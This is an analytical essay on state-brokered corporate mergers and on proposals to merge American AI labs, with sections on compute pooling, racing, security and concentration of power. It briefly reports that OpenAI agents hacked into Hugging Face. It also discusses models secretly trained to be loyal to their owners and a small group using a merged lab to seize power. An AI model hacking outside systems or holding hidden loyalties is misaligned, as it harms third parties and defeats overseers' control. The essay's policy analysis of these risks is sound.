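Beijing has used state companies to invest in AI through partnerships and new businesses. From the start of 2025 to early December 2026, central enterprises carried out more than 1,100 restructuring projects worth about 6.8 trillion yuan ($1 trillion), according to 24 Chasa's *Китай създаде нова държавна компания за специализирани химикали* (2026). Over 380 were in emerging industries, including AI, medicine and electric cars. One brought together FAW and Zhuoyu, which makes assisted-driving systems, according to UDN. In October 2026 the government founded another central enterprise, National Data Group, to work with data.

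Some of this work follows the research consortium model. According to China Daily, central enterprises have launched a consortium for embodied intelligence, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. In June 2026 Shu Wenqi of the China Institute for Urban Development called for open research consortia and for state capital to concentrate on fields such as AI (ECNS, *Green growth, stable energy prioritized*, 2026).

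None of these deals merges the private companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, that make China's best-known language models. SASAC does not own those companies, so it could not combine them by transferring shares between state owners. The government would first have to buy or seize control of them, or pressure them in some other way, such as through licences.

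## Statistical studies of state-made champions

Most of what people believe about national champions comes from histories of single companies, which are a biased sample. British Leyland's collapse led to parliamentary debates and many books, while a merger that quietly cut costs attracts little writing. Supporters of champions also choose their examples selectively, citing Airbus far more often than the YS-11. Economists have tried to reduce this bias by studying many firms at once.

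### Why merged firms can look worse than they are

Governments tend to merge weak firms, which can distort comparisons between merged and independent firms. Suppose an industry has ten healthy firms, which cut their costs by 3 per cent a year, and ten weak ones, which cut theirs by 1 per cent. The government merges eight of the weak firms and two of the healthy ones, and merging adds one percentage point to each firm's rate. The merged firms then cut costs by an average of 2.4 per cent a year, and the independent firms by 2.6 per cent. A researcher who compared these averages would conclude that merging did harm, although it helped every firm that merged.

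Comparing weak firms only with weak firms, and healthy firms only with healthy ones, gives the right answer of one point in both cases. Economists call this matching. In practice nobody labels firms as weak or healthy, so researchers match them on things they can observe, such as size, industry and past profits. Matching fails if ministers know something the data do not show, for example that a firm's biggest customer is about to leave.

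State aid often arrives with the merger, which creates the opposite error. If each merged firm in the example also received a grant for new machines, and the machines alone produced the extra point, the matched comparison would still show a gain of one point even though the merger achieved nothing. Renesas presents this difficulty because within about a year it got fresh capital, a new chief executive and a plan to close factories.

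### Building a comparison

Another method is to compare how two groups of firms changed after a policy that affected only one of them. Rubens did this for Chinese cigarette manufacturers. He counted a county as affected if at least one of its factories produced fewer than 100,000 cases in 2001, the limit below which factories were to be closed. Between 2002 and 2006, manufacturers' spending on tobacco leaf and other materials, relative to wages, fell by half in the affected counties. The ratio also fell by 15 per cent elsewhere, so a before-and-after comparison of the affected counties alone would have overstated the policy's effect.

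The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the policy. Rubens checked that they had changed in similar ways before 2002. He also looked for factories that had raised their output to just above the limit to escape closure, and found no sign of them.

Many finance researchers do without control groups by measuring how share prices move when companies announce a merger. The economist Richard Caves acknowledged that these "event studies" avoid having to infer a merger's effects from later data, but noted that sceptics worry that investors' expectations may prove wrong. The method is especially doubtful for state-brokered mergers because share prices can rise when investors expect subsidies or less competition. Dongfeng's shares also jumped on news of a merger that never took place.

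When a country has only one industry of the kind, there may be no unaffected group to compare it with. Researchers can then build a structural model, as Myojo and Ohashi did for Nippon Steel. They fit equations for the behaviour of firms and customers to real data, then use them to simulate what would have happened without the policy. The weakness of this method is that the simulated outcome depends on the researchers' assumptions.

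### Mergers in Britain

*Mergers and economic performance* (Cowling, 1980) reports a University of Warwick project on British mergers, which found no general gain in efficiency. Some merged firms improved, but often no faster than they probably would have alone, and others got worse. This agrees with Stoneman's finding on ICL. But the project relied heavily on detailed studies of a small number of mergers, and it could follow most of them for only a few years, when a merged firm is still paying to reorganise and has seen little of the benefit.

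A later study with far more data, *The Impact of Mergers and Acquisitions on Company Employment* by Conyon, Girma and colleagues, was more favourable. It examined British takeovers and mergers from 1967 to 1996 and found that merged firms cut their workforces substantially and used labour more efficiently. The effect was largest in mergers between firms in related businesses and, above all, in hostile takeovers.

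Governments usually merge related firms, so part of this finding supports state-brokered mergers. However, the merged firms reduced their joint output, as Williamson's model predicts when a merger lets a firm charge more. A private buyer can also dismiss workers whom a government would protect. France, for example, has tried to protect jobs in the satellite merger. The savings from a state-brokered merger may therefore be smaller than those Conyon and colleagues found.

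English hospitals provide a better test of mergers that a government wanted. About half of England's short-term general hospitals merged between 1997 and 2006, and the government said the mergers would improve care. *Can governments do it better?* (Gaynor, Laudicella and Propper, 2012) argues that politics largely determined which hospitals merged, so the choice may have had little to do with how each would have performed. If so, the merged hospitals were not weaker to begin with, and the usual bias is much smaller. The paper compares finances, productivity, waiting times and the quality of treatment, and finds little change except that the merged hospitals treated fewer patients.

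Unlike makers of aircraft or chips, hospitals do not export or spread the cost of a new design over more sales, so the study provides little evidence about the largest gains that governments promise from industrial mergers. But it does test the more common claim that one management team can run two sites at lower cost than two teams can.

### Which Japanese industries received help

Beason and Weinstein (1993), in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)*, found that a disproportionate share of the Japanese government's support went to sectors that grew slowly, although the country's rapid growth made its industrial policy look successful. They compared the support for different sectors with their later growth, and found no evidence that it raised productivity.

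They also found that much of the help went to sectors with decreasing returns to scale, where doubling every input less than doubles output. The usual argument for champions depends on increasing returns. If those estimates are right, officials often supported industries where larger firms would have been no more efficient.

Selection makes the rest of the result harder to interpret. A government that helps declining industries will appear to cause their decline even if its help slows it, as in the invented example of merged firms. MITI's long effort to protect coal mining would make industrial policy look worse in such a comparison whether or not it saved any mines. The finding is therefore strong evidence that Japanese officials did not mainly pick winners, but weaker evidence that their support did nothing.

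Sakakibara and Porter (2001) tested whether Japanese firms that faced tougher rivals at home sold more abroad. Mariko Sakakibara had also co-written the study of Japanese research consortia. *Competing At Home To Win Abroad* used a broad sample of industries and measured rivalry by how much firms' market shares changed over time. Three firms that hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of a market every year may have stopped competing. A standard index of concentration would be the same for that market as for one where three firms of the same sizes are still competing and keep taking customers from each other.

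Sakakibara and Porter found that Japanese industries with more domestic rivalry had larger shares of world exports, and that the link was strongest where firms spent heavily on research. Trade protection reduced exports. They concluded that competition at home, "not monopoly, collusion, or a sheltered home market", made Japanese firms competitive abroad.

This fits the carmakers that refused MITI's three groups. It fits less well with the protection those carmakers had until 1965, although an average across industries can hide a few where temporary protection helped. Market shares may also move for reasons other than rivalry. A new technology can shift them and create export opportunities at the same time, and the link would then appear even if competition had contributed nothing. In a later article, *Competition in Japan* (2004), Porter and Sakakibara point out that Japan's policies to limit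 competition covered only part of the economy. Its export successes therefore do not show that those policies worked.

### Spreading subsidies among Chinese firms

A government that wants to help an industry must also decide how many firms to pay. Dividing 100 million yuan equally among ten firms leaves the competition between them unchanged, while giving it all to one firm lets that firm undersell better rivals. Aghion, Cai and colleagues studied this choice in *Industrial Policy and Competition* (2015), using data on all medium and large Chinese firms from 1998 to 2007. They looked at subsidies, tax holidays, cheap loans and tariffs.

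They measured competition with the Lerner index, which is the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit, divided by the price. A firm that charges 100 for something that costs 80 to make scores 0.2, and a firm with no power over its price scores zero. Aid did more for productivity growth in competitive sectors, and also when the government spread it across firms or gave it to younger and more productive ones. In an earlier version of the paper, published in 2011, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues addressed champions more directly, arguing that aid works better when the government does not concentrate it on one or a few firms.

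The large sample helps, but Chinese officials did not distribute aid at random. A province might spread money widely in a sector where many firms were already improving, and concentrate it in a sector where it wanted to save one failing employer. Aid to the failing firm would then look less effective than it was. The study also does not show what would have happened if the firms had merged, because a merger changes the number of competitors as well as who gets the money.

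### Favouring selected shipyards

The most detailed study of a government choosing among firms concerns Chinese shipbuilding. From 2006 China supported the industry with cheap land, cheap steel and long-term loans. Ship prices collapsed in the financial crisis, and in 2009 the government stopped approving new shipyards. In 2013 it set standards for a "White List" of yards that would get priority for subsidies and bank loans, hoping to create a few firms that could compete with the largest foreign groups.

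In *Industrial Policy Implementation*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) built a structural model from data on 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean shipyards from 1998 to early 2014. In the model, each yard decides every quarter how much to build. Chinese yards also decide whether to close and how much to invest, while outsiders decide whether to open new ones. China did not publish its subsidies, so Barwick and her co-authors inferred them from the drop in Chinese yards' costs after the policy began. They then simulated the industry from 2006 to 2050 with and without the subsidies.

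The Chinese government spent an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) supporting its shipbuilders between 2006 and 2013. The aid raised China's share of the world market from 29 to 42 per cent, but 70 per cent of the extra output replaced ships that Japanese and South Korean yards would have built. In the long run, each 100 yuan of aid brought Chinese shipbuilders 18 yuan of additional profit.

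Most of the money, 431 billion yuan, helped new yards open. In the model, 143 yards opened by 2013, compared with 64 without aid, and the new yards were mostly small and inefficient. The government was therefore consolidating an industry that its own subsidies had fragmented. In a VoxEU column on an earlier version of the research, the three economists wrote that the cost of attracting new firms and then consolidating them far exceeded the profits.

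To test the White List, they ranked the yards by expected profit in 2013 and simulated giving aid only to the top 56, the number of White List yards in their data. Each 100 yuan of aid then raised profits by 71 yuan, compared with 37 yuan when every yard received aid. Only 31 of the government's 56 choices were in the top 56. The government favoured state-owned yards, which made up 65 per cent of its choices and 55 per cent of the top 56.

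The figure of 71 yuan is good evidence that choosing firms well can matter a great deal, but it is for a list that no government drew up. The same model was used to choose the yards and to score the results, which probably makes the choices look better than they were. Officials would not have had the model's estimates of each yard's costs, and they had political reasons to protect state firms. There is some evidence from other industries that favouring state firms is inefficient. *Exploiting or Augmenting Labor?* (Rubens, Wu and Xu, 2026) found that private Chinese producers of metals such as aluminium and copper used labour much more productively than state-owned ones, though the domestically owned private firms also used more power to hold down wages.

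Even the model's list returned less in profit than it cost, so profit alone does not justify the aid. Barwick and her co-authors found no sign that yards learned to build more cheaply as they built more, and little market power for China to take from foreign firms. A better argument is that cheaper ships lowered freight rates, which they estimate increased China's trade by about $144 billion a year. That is far more than the average annual subsidy of $11.3 billion, but it is the value of the added trade, not the gain from it. The navy may have benefited too, since some of the subsidised state yards also built warships.

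The least certain step in the study is the estimate of the subsidies, because anything else that lowered Chinese yards' costs after 2005 would count as government aid. Barwick and her co-authors allowed for a general trend in costs and also tried leaving out the newest yards, but neither made much difference.

The shipbuilding results are compatible with those of Aghion and his colleagues, although one study favours selecting firms and the other favours spreading aid. The 56 shipyards are still a large number of competitors, and Aghion and his colleagues also found that it helped to favour more productive firms. Both studies support backing several efficient companies, but neither gives much support to choosing only one, or to choosing a firm because the state owns it.

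Timing mattered about as much as selection in the shipbuilding model. The same amount of aid returned 70 per cent if spent during the slump and 38 per cent if spent during the boom, when yards were already full. The government had actually provided 90 per cent of its aid by 2008.

### The evidence in favour

The best-known recent evidence for industrial policy comes from South Korea. In *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025), the economist Nathan Lane studied the government's drive to build up heavy industry and chemicals between 1973 and 1979. He compared the industries it supported with other manufacturing before, during and after the drive. The supported industries grew faster and became better exporters, and the gains lasted after the support ended. Industries that bought their products also benefited.

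Barwick and her co-authors note that the drive also helped the chaebol, South Korea's large family-controlled groups, to dominate the economy. But the country did not usually rely on a single group. For example, Hyundai, Samsung and Daewoo all built ships and competed for the same foreign orders.

Lane also reviewed the wider literature with Réka Juhász and Dani Rodrik in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (2024). They argue that older studies mostly compared support with growth and could not establish which caused the other, while newer work uses better methods and is more favourable to industrial policy on the whole. This is a fair criticism of comparisons like Beason and Weinstein's. But better methods do not always produce favourable results, as the shipbuilding study shows. In a separate paper, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur call the success of shipbuilding programmes in Europe,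 Japan, South Korea and China "mixed".

Large aircraft are the strongest case for having very few firms. Workers take far fewer hours to build the hundredth aircraft of a type than the first, so dividing orders among many makers keeps all of them inexperienced. Lanier Benkard modelled this in *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft* (2004). In his simulations, the concentrated market produced only about 10 per cent less total benefit than an ideal planner could have achieved, and rules to limit concentration reduced the benefit. This supports tolerating a concentrated industry, but it does not show that a government should create one, because the aircraft market had become concentrated mostly without government direction.

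Learning is also easy to overestimate. American shipyards in the Second World War are a classic example of learning, but later research cited by Barwick and her co-authors attributes half of their improvement to new equipment.

A government may have another reason to support a home firm if the firm's product becomes more useful as more people use it. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026) models two countries that each subsidise their own firm's research, while the country where the customers live also taxes the foreign firm's sales. Under some conditions both countries end up better off than with no intervention, even though neither is trying to help the other. The result is theoretical, and it does not address whether rivals should merge, because each country in the model has only one firm from the start.

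A large firm can also help the companies around it. *Superstars or Super-Villains?* (2025) finds that other manufacturers in Indonesia were more productive and grew faster where leading firms had a larger share of the same industry and province. Suppliers and customers of the leading firms gained too. But the state had not created these firms, and productive regions may have attracted them.

All these arguments require a government to support the right industries by roughly the right amount. *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policies in the Global Economy* (2024) simulates what happens when it cannot. China gains considerably if it sets the best subsidy in each of 22 sectors. The simulation then draws each of China's subsidies at random 1,000 times, from a tenth of the best level to nearly twice that level, while other countries set theirs correctly. China's gains are usually small, and in many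 of the draws it loses. Real officials would probably do better than a random draw, but the shipbuilding list suggests that they can also err consistently in the same direction.

### Supporting an industry, supporting a firm and merging rivals

A government with 90 million yuan for an industry of three firms could give each firm 30 million, give all 90 million to one and leave the other two to compete with it, or merge the three and give the money to the new company. If a single favoured firm wastes the money, customers can still buy from its two rivals, whereas after a merger they can buy only from the company that wasted it or from abroad.

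Most of the statistical evidence concerns the first two choices. Beason and Weinstein measured support for whole industries, as did Lane. Aghion and his colleagues measured how governments divided aid among firms, and the White List was a test of favouring some shipyards over others without merging them. Sakakibara and Porter studied rivalry, so their results only indirectly suggest what an industry might lose when a merger removes competitors.

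Direct studies of mergers that a government ordered or encouraged are much rarer. They cover Japanese steel, American weapons, Chinese steel and cigarettes, and English hospitals. The merger that formed Nippon Steel had the best result of those studied. The two companies had wanted to merge, and they still had several large domestic rivals afterwards.

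## Proposals to merge American AI labs, 2023 to 2026

The leading American AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete hard for customers, researchers and chips, so the American government would probably have to initiate a merger between them, unlike the merger that formed Nippon Steel. Since 2023 a senator, a former OpenAI researcher and OpenAI's chief executive have raised the idea, but by early December 2026 the government had announced no plan to merge the labs. That year it discussed buying shares in them and got several to accept outside safety checks, both of which would leave them as separate competitors.

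### The Manhattan Project comparison

Most of the proposals borrow from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In 2023 Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked whether the government should bring the leading AI developers together in the same way.

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, predicted that some form of government AI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected companies to come close within a few years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to follow soon after, and he thought no government would leave that to start-ups.

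Aschenbrenner wrote that the labs would "voluntarily" merge, and the quotation marks are his. He imagined a joint venture between the labs, the large cloud computing companies and the government, perhaps working under defence contracts as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707.

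Aschenbrenner also expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical systems on its own, to change minds in Washington. A milder version happened in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The government responded with a voluntary safety agreement, which Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) praised as faster than years of rulemaking. That the agreement was voluntary counts against Aschenbrenner's forecast, although the forecast runs until 2028.

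In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation, according to Berg and Ho's *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025). The commission proposed funding and contracts for AI companies but did not call for a merger. Its proposal was closer to the original Manhattan Project than what Aschenbrenner described, because DuPont, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran plants for that project under contract and remained separate companies.

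Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. One difference is that the bomb had a single customer, whereas the labs already sell their models to millions of people and businesses. A merged lab would have to either keep serving those customers or abandon them.

### Washington in 2026

In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AGI might be better as a government project. Such a project could be a merger, but it could equally be a new public laboratory or a set of contracts.

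In June President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). One proposal was for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent, but Anthropic had not held such talks, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. When TIME later asked Trump about investing in the two companies, he said "I might". His model was the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which did not include a board seat.

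OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, at which 5 per cent would be worth $70 billion. But a shareholder with 5 per cent cannot make a company merge. Small stakes in several labs might still weaken competition a little, because the government would own part of whichever lab lost customers.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that each company promised technical controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The accord is voluntary and does not create a government auditor. The companies will meet regularly to agree on safety standards, but the accord goes no further toward combining their work.

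Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It is building a system for labs to report hacks and other incidents, and has commissioned a report on AI's risks. Members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. The Justice Department set up its own task force to coordinate investigations, lawsuits and legal advice, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Neither body has announced any plan to reorganise the industry.

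Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks both parties might support measures against the theft of AI models, tighter export controls and protection for whistleblowers. But Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. A law ordering a merger would face the same obstacle unless Trump wanted it.

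The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he wrote that he did not want to rescue the owners. Nationalized labs could remain separate and compete under one owner, as China's state carmakers do, although the government could merge them at any time.

Altman discussed an actual merger in October, when he told OpenAI's employees about three proposals for developing superintelligence safely. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported them, and 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* gave a fuller account. Altman preferred an international regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Another proposal was to merge the main labs, or to channel their output through a body like CERN, the European physics laboratory,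 that would supply new models to participating countries. He called this the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, who had suggested it about ten years earlier. The third possibility was for one company to get so far ahead that it could deprive all the others of computing power, which Altman said was clearly bad.

The report relied on two people who knew about the meeting. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) notes that the report did not describe a formal OpenAI strategy. Altman wanted the company to decide within a year which proposal to support, but said it must not give ground to competitors in the meantime. Iiyama described the same problem among Japanese firms in 1972.

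### What pooled computing would buy

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and more operations usually produce a better model. A merged lab could use several companies' chips to train a single model. Berg and Ho, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, estimated how large a model a national project could train.

They supposed that the project would spend as large a share of the American economy as NASA did at the peak of the Apollo programme. That comes to about $244 billion a year, and they assumed three years of it. Their calculation of the number of operations in one 100-day training run was

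*0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 billion × 22 billion × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹*

The 0.8 is the share of spending that goes to hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each dollar buying 30 per cent more computing than the year before. In the first year a dollar buys 22 billion operations a second, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. Chips do useful work at only about 40 per cent of full speed, but they can run twice as fast with less precise numbers.

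OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so this run would be roughly 5,700 times as large. A different method, based on the growth of Nvidia's chip sales, gave 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho's headline figure was 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could secure this supply with powers such as those in the Defense Production Act.

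They assumed plenty of money and political support, and acknowledged that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. Engineers also have to test their methods on models of intermediate size before attempting one this large, and extra money does little to shorten that work.

Most of the increase comes from the spending and very little from the merger. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling existing computing power in one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much as before. The computing used for the biggest models had been growing about fourfold a year, so a merger alone would bring the next generation forward by about a year. This would happen only once, because the merged lab would have to buy more chips for any further increase.

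Some of these assumptions are out of date. The project did not start in 2025, so its three years of spending can no longer finish by the end of 2027. American technology companies have also reached the scale that Berg and Ho had in mind, and together now invest well over $244 billion a year in data centres. Anthropic alone has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade (*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Common Dreams). That averages about $52 billion a year, more than a fifth of the imagined project's annual budget. A merger would now mostly combine money that companies are spending anyway. The merged lab would also inherit their contracts, and Anthropic reportedly cannot cancel about 80 per cent of its commitments.

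The government can obtain some computing power without merging labs. Several developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing power to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI for scientific research, according to Townhall. This is about 1 per cent of what the national project would spend in a year.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that whether more than one lab can afford to train models depends on sales as well as costs. They are responding to a common argument that a merger is inevitable because training will become too expensive for more than one lab. If training a model costs $100 billion and customers will pay $250 billion for its services, two labs that split the market would each take in $125 billion and cover their costs. A merger would save the second lab's $100 billion, but customers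 would lose their choice of supplier, and competition might have produced enough improvement to justify the extra spending.

### Racing at home and against China

A lab that expects a competitor to release a better model next month has a reason to cut its safety testing short. A merged lab would have no American competitor to worry about. If it were a year ahead of China, it could delay a risky model for three months and still be nine months ahead. Delaying is harder for separate labs, because a lab that waited alone would lose three months to its American competitors.

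Hadshar and Davidson agree that a merger would probably reduce racing between Western labs, but doubt that the reduction would be large. Teams inside the merged lab might race each other, and regulators could slow several labs at once. Competition can also improve safety, because labs look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

The labs have begun looking for ways to slow down together. More than 1,300 of their employees signed a letter in 2026 asking the industry to "pace the frontier". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reportedly plan to open a joint standards body by early 2027, but disagree about whether it should test models itself. Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a draft bill under which the Commerce Department could stop a lab from training or using an AI system that might cause more than $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously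 injure more than 50 people. These efforts show that many people in the industry want coordination, but none of them yet binds a lab that wants to go faster. It is too early to tell whether the labs can coordinate without a merger.

The number of labs also affects the risk of accidents. If each of three labs had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one such accident would be 14.3 per cent. One merged lab that was just as careful would have a 5 per cent chance. However, it would probably be training a more powerful model, and no competitor with the same expertise would be checking its work.

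The effect on China is harder to predict. A merger that lengthened the American lead would give the United States more time to be careful, but China might respond by merging its own labs. Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead and each country's merger brings its AGI forward by six months. The lead would still be twelve months, but both countries would have six months less to prepare. Beijing would first have to gain control of its private AI companies, but it has far more practice at merging large companies than Washington. Hadshar and Davidson add that China might try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan to stop the supply of chips. It might also be politically difficult to pause an American project created to beat China, however long its lead.

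Bureaucracy could also slow a government project, which would use up some of the year gained by pooling chips. Aschenbrenner accepts much of this criticism. He is not confident that a government project would be competent, but he thinks start-ups under commercial pressure would handle a crisis worse.

### One site to protect

A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could protect its weights if Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. He wants the government to vet and monitor researchers and guard the data centres. Merging labs would leave fewer security systems that could fail, and more money to spend on each.

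But the risk of theft also depends on the number of people and buildings, and a merged lab might have more of both than the separate labs combined. It would also be a more attractive target, so serious attacks might begin before its defences were ready. If an attack succeeded, the thief would get the country's best model. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and a strong motive.

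The government could also protect several labs, or require them to protect themselves. Wiblin thinks that China may already be stealing weights from American companies, and that Congress could order the companies to fix this before they train more powerful models. Security is therefore a good argument for strict federal standards. It justifies a merger only if the government could protect one lab properly but not three or four.

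### Who would control a merged lab

Hadshar and Davidson's main objection is that a merger would give a few people too much power. Competing labs have the expertise to notice if a rival has trained a model to be secretly loyal to its owner, and a reason to say so. They also have to sell their best models to keep their customers. A merged lab could reserve its best model for itself and the government. It would probably also be closer to the president, since he has more time for one lab than for five. Hadshar and Davidson think that, at worst, a small group could use the merged lab to seize power permanently.

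Aschenbrenner has the opposite fear, that the head of a private lab with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He notes that democracies do not keep nuclear weapons in check by letting several companies own them. He would put the project under the same chain of command as the armed forces, with its leaders subject to Senate confirmation. He also wants Congress involved, unlike in the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret even from the vice president.

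Hadshar and Davidson reply that rules written for a single project are easier to abandon than competition. A president who disliked an oversight board could weaken it, but he could not quickly create a second lab to act as a check on the first. Aschenbrenner is right that private control of such a technology would be dangerous, but elected officials could supervise several labs without owning or merging them.

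Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute opposes government control of AI altogether. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for the state to manage or own the new technology, always for reasons such as safety, security and jobs. That is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but some of them were right. The American government took control of nuclear weapons from the start, and few people now think it should have left them to private companies.

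Hadshar and Davidson guess that merging Western labs would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They call this guess very uncertain, and think a well-designed version of either arrangement, merged or separate, would be much better than a bad version of the other.

### Losing different approaches

A merger can also reduce the number of methods that researchers try. Suppose three labs are working on the same problem, such as getting a model to keep learning after training. Each uses a different method and has an independent 30 per cent chance of solving it. The chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 65.7 per cent. If the labs merged and put everyone on one method, pooling their people and chips would have to raise that method's chance of success from 30 per cent to more than 65.7 per cent to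 improve on what the separate labs had.

In practice the labs' chances are not independent. Their researchers read the same papers, move between companies and build on the same basic designs. Suppose all three rely on an idea that has only a 60 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, each lab has a 50 per cent chance of solving the problem, and if it is wrong, all of them fail. Each lab still succeeds 30 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one does is now

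*0.6 × (1 − 0.5³) = 52.5 per cent*

A merger destroys less variety when the labs have more in common. If they were all doing the same thing, the merged lab would only need to beat 30 per cent.

A merged lab could also run several teams. The Manhattan Project built plants to enrich uranium in three ways, made plutonium as well, and worked on two types of bomb. When scientists found in 1944 that the simpler type would not work with plutonium, they were already developing the other. Three teams with a 30 per cent chance each would be as likely to succeed as the three separate labs. If sharing results raised each team's chance to 35 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise to 72.5 per cent.

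However, keeping three teams gives up much of the saving that was meant to justify the merger, and it depends on managers being willing to fund methods they do not believe in. A merger would give one person the power to shut down research at any of the former labs, which no lab head has while they are separate. If the merged lab closed one of its three teams, each of the other two would need a better than 41 per cent chance of success to match the separate labs. The merged lab could then repeat the mistake of MITI's Fifth Generation project, which backed a single idea.

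The example understates the benefit of merging in one way, because it counts a problem as solved once any lab solves it. A separate lab might keep its solution secret while the others spent months looking for one, but everyone in a merged lab could use the solution immediately.

### Researchers who can leave

Unlike the furnaces in a steel merger, AI researchers can leave the merged company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a competitor. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the company's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned as chief executive within days.

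If three labs with 400 leading researchers each merged and a quarter of the researchers left, the 300 who left could nearly staff another lab. Some might leave because they object to military work, and others because they object to the new managers. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, and employees who own shares would have little reason to stay if the government paid too little for those shares.

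Researchers at Aschenbrenner's secure site would have "reduced freedom to leave". This might protect secrets, but it would also discourage people from joining, especially those with offers from abroad. Controlling computing power would probably be more effective, because researchers who left would need a huge number of chips to compete and might not find them in the United States if the merged lab had most of them. They could still take their knowledge to another country, which is what the government would most want to prevent.

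### Merging only part of the work

Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central project could be limited to safety testing and pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would train them further for particular uses and compete to sell them.

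This proposal resembles China Tower, the Chinese mobile phone operators' joint tower company. The proposal would remove the most expensive duplication and the race to train the largest model. But the labs compete largely on the quality of their underlying models, whereas phone towers are much the same whoever builds them. So the labs would probably resist, as Japanese computer makers did when MITI wanted them to share an operating system. Any fault that the safety tests missed would also end up in every company's products.

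Hadshar and Davidson also describe an arrangement in which the labs stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. To keep one lab from getting too far ahead, the government could require the leading lab to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Both rules would address the dangers of racing without merging the labs, but officials would need to understand the models well enough to enforce them.

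Aschenbrenner proposes a partnership with allied countries, modeled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against anyone without each other's consent. He would include Britain because DeepMind is there, and Japan and South Korea because they help supply the chips. He thinks the allies would also act as a check on how the United States used superintelligence.

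The Quebec Agreement, however, is a discouraging precedent for the smaller partners. In 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing most nuclear secrets with Britain, which then had to build its own bomb. An ally that moved its best researchers to an American site could be shut out in the same way. The Airbus partners were safer because none could easily build the aircraft without the others' factories, though this arrangement cost more. The CERN-like body that Altman described would also share its results among countries, but CERN does basic physics and has no product that its members' companies compete to sell.

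## Legal routes to a merger of American AI labs

No American law lets the president order AI labs to merge, and the Clayton Act of 1914 would probably stop the largest ones from merging voluntarily. The government could decline to challenge a merger, protect cooperation between separate labs, pressure the labs through contracts and computing power, or ask Congress for a special statute.

### What the Clayton Act forbids

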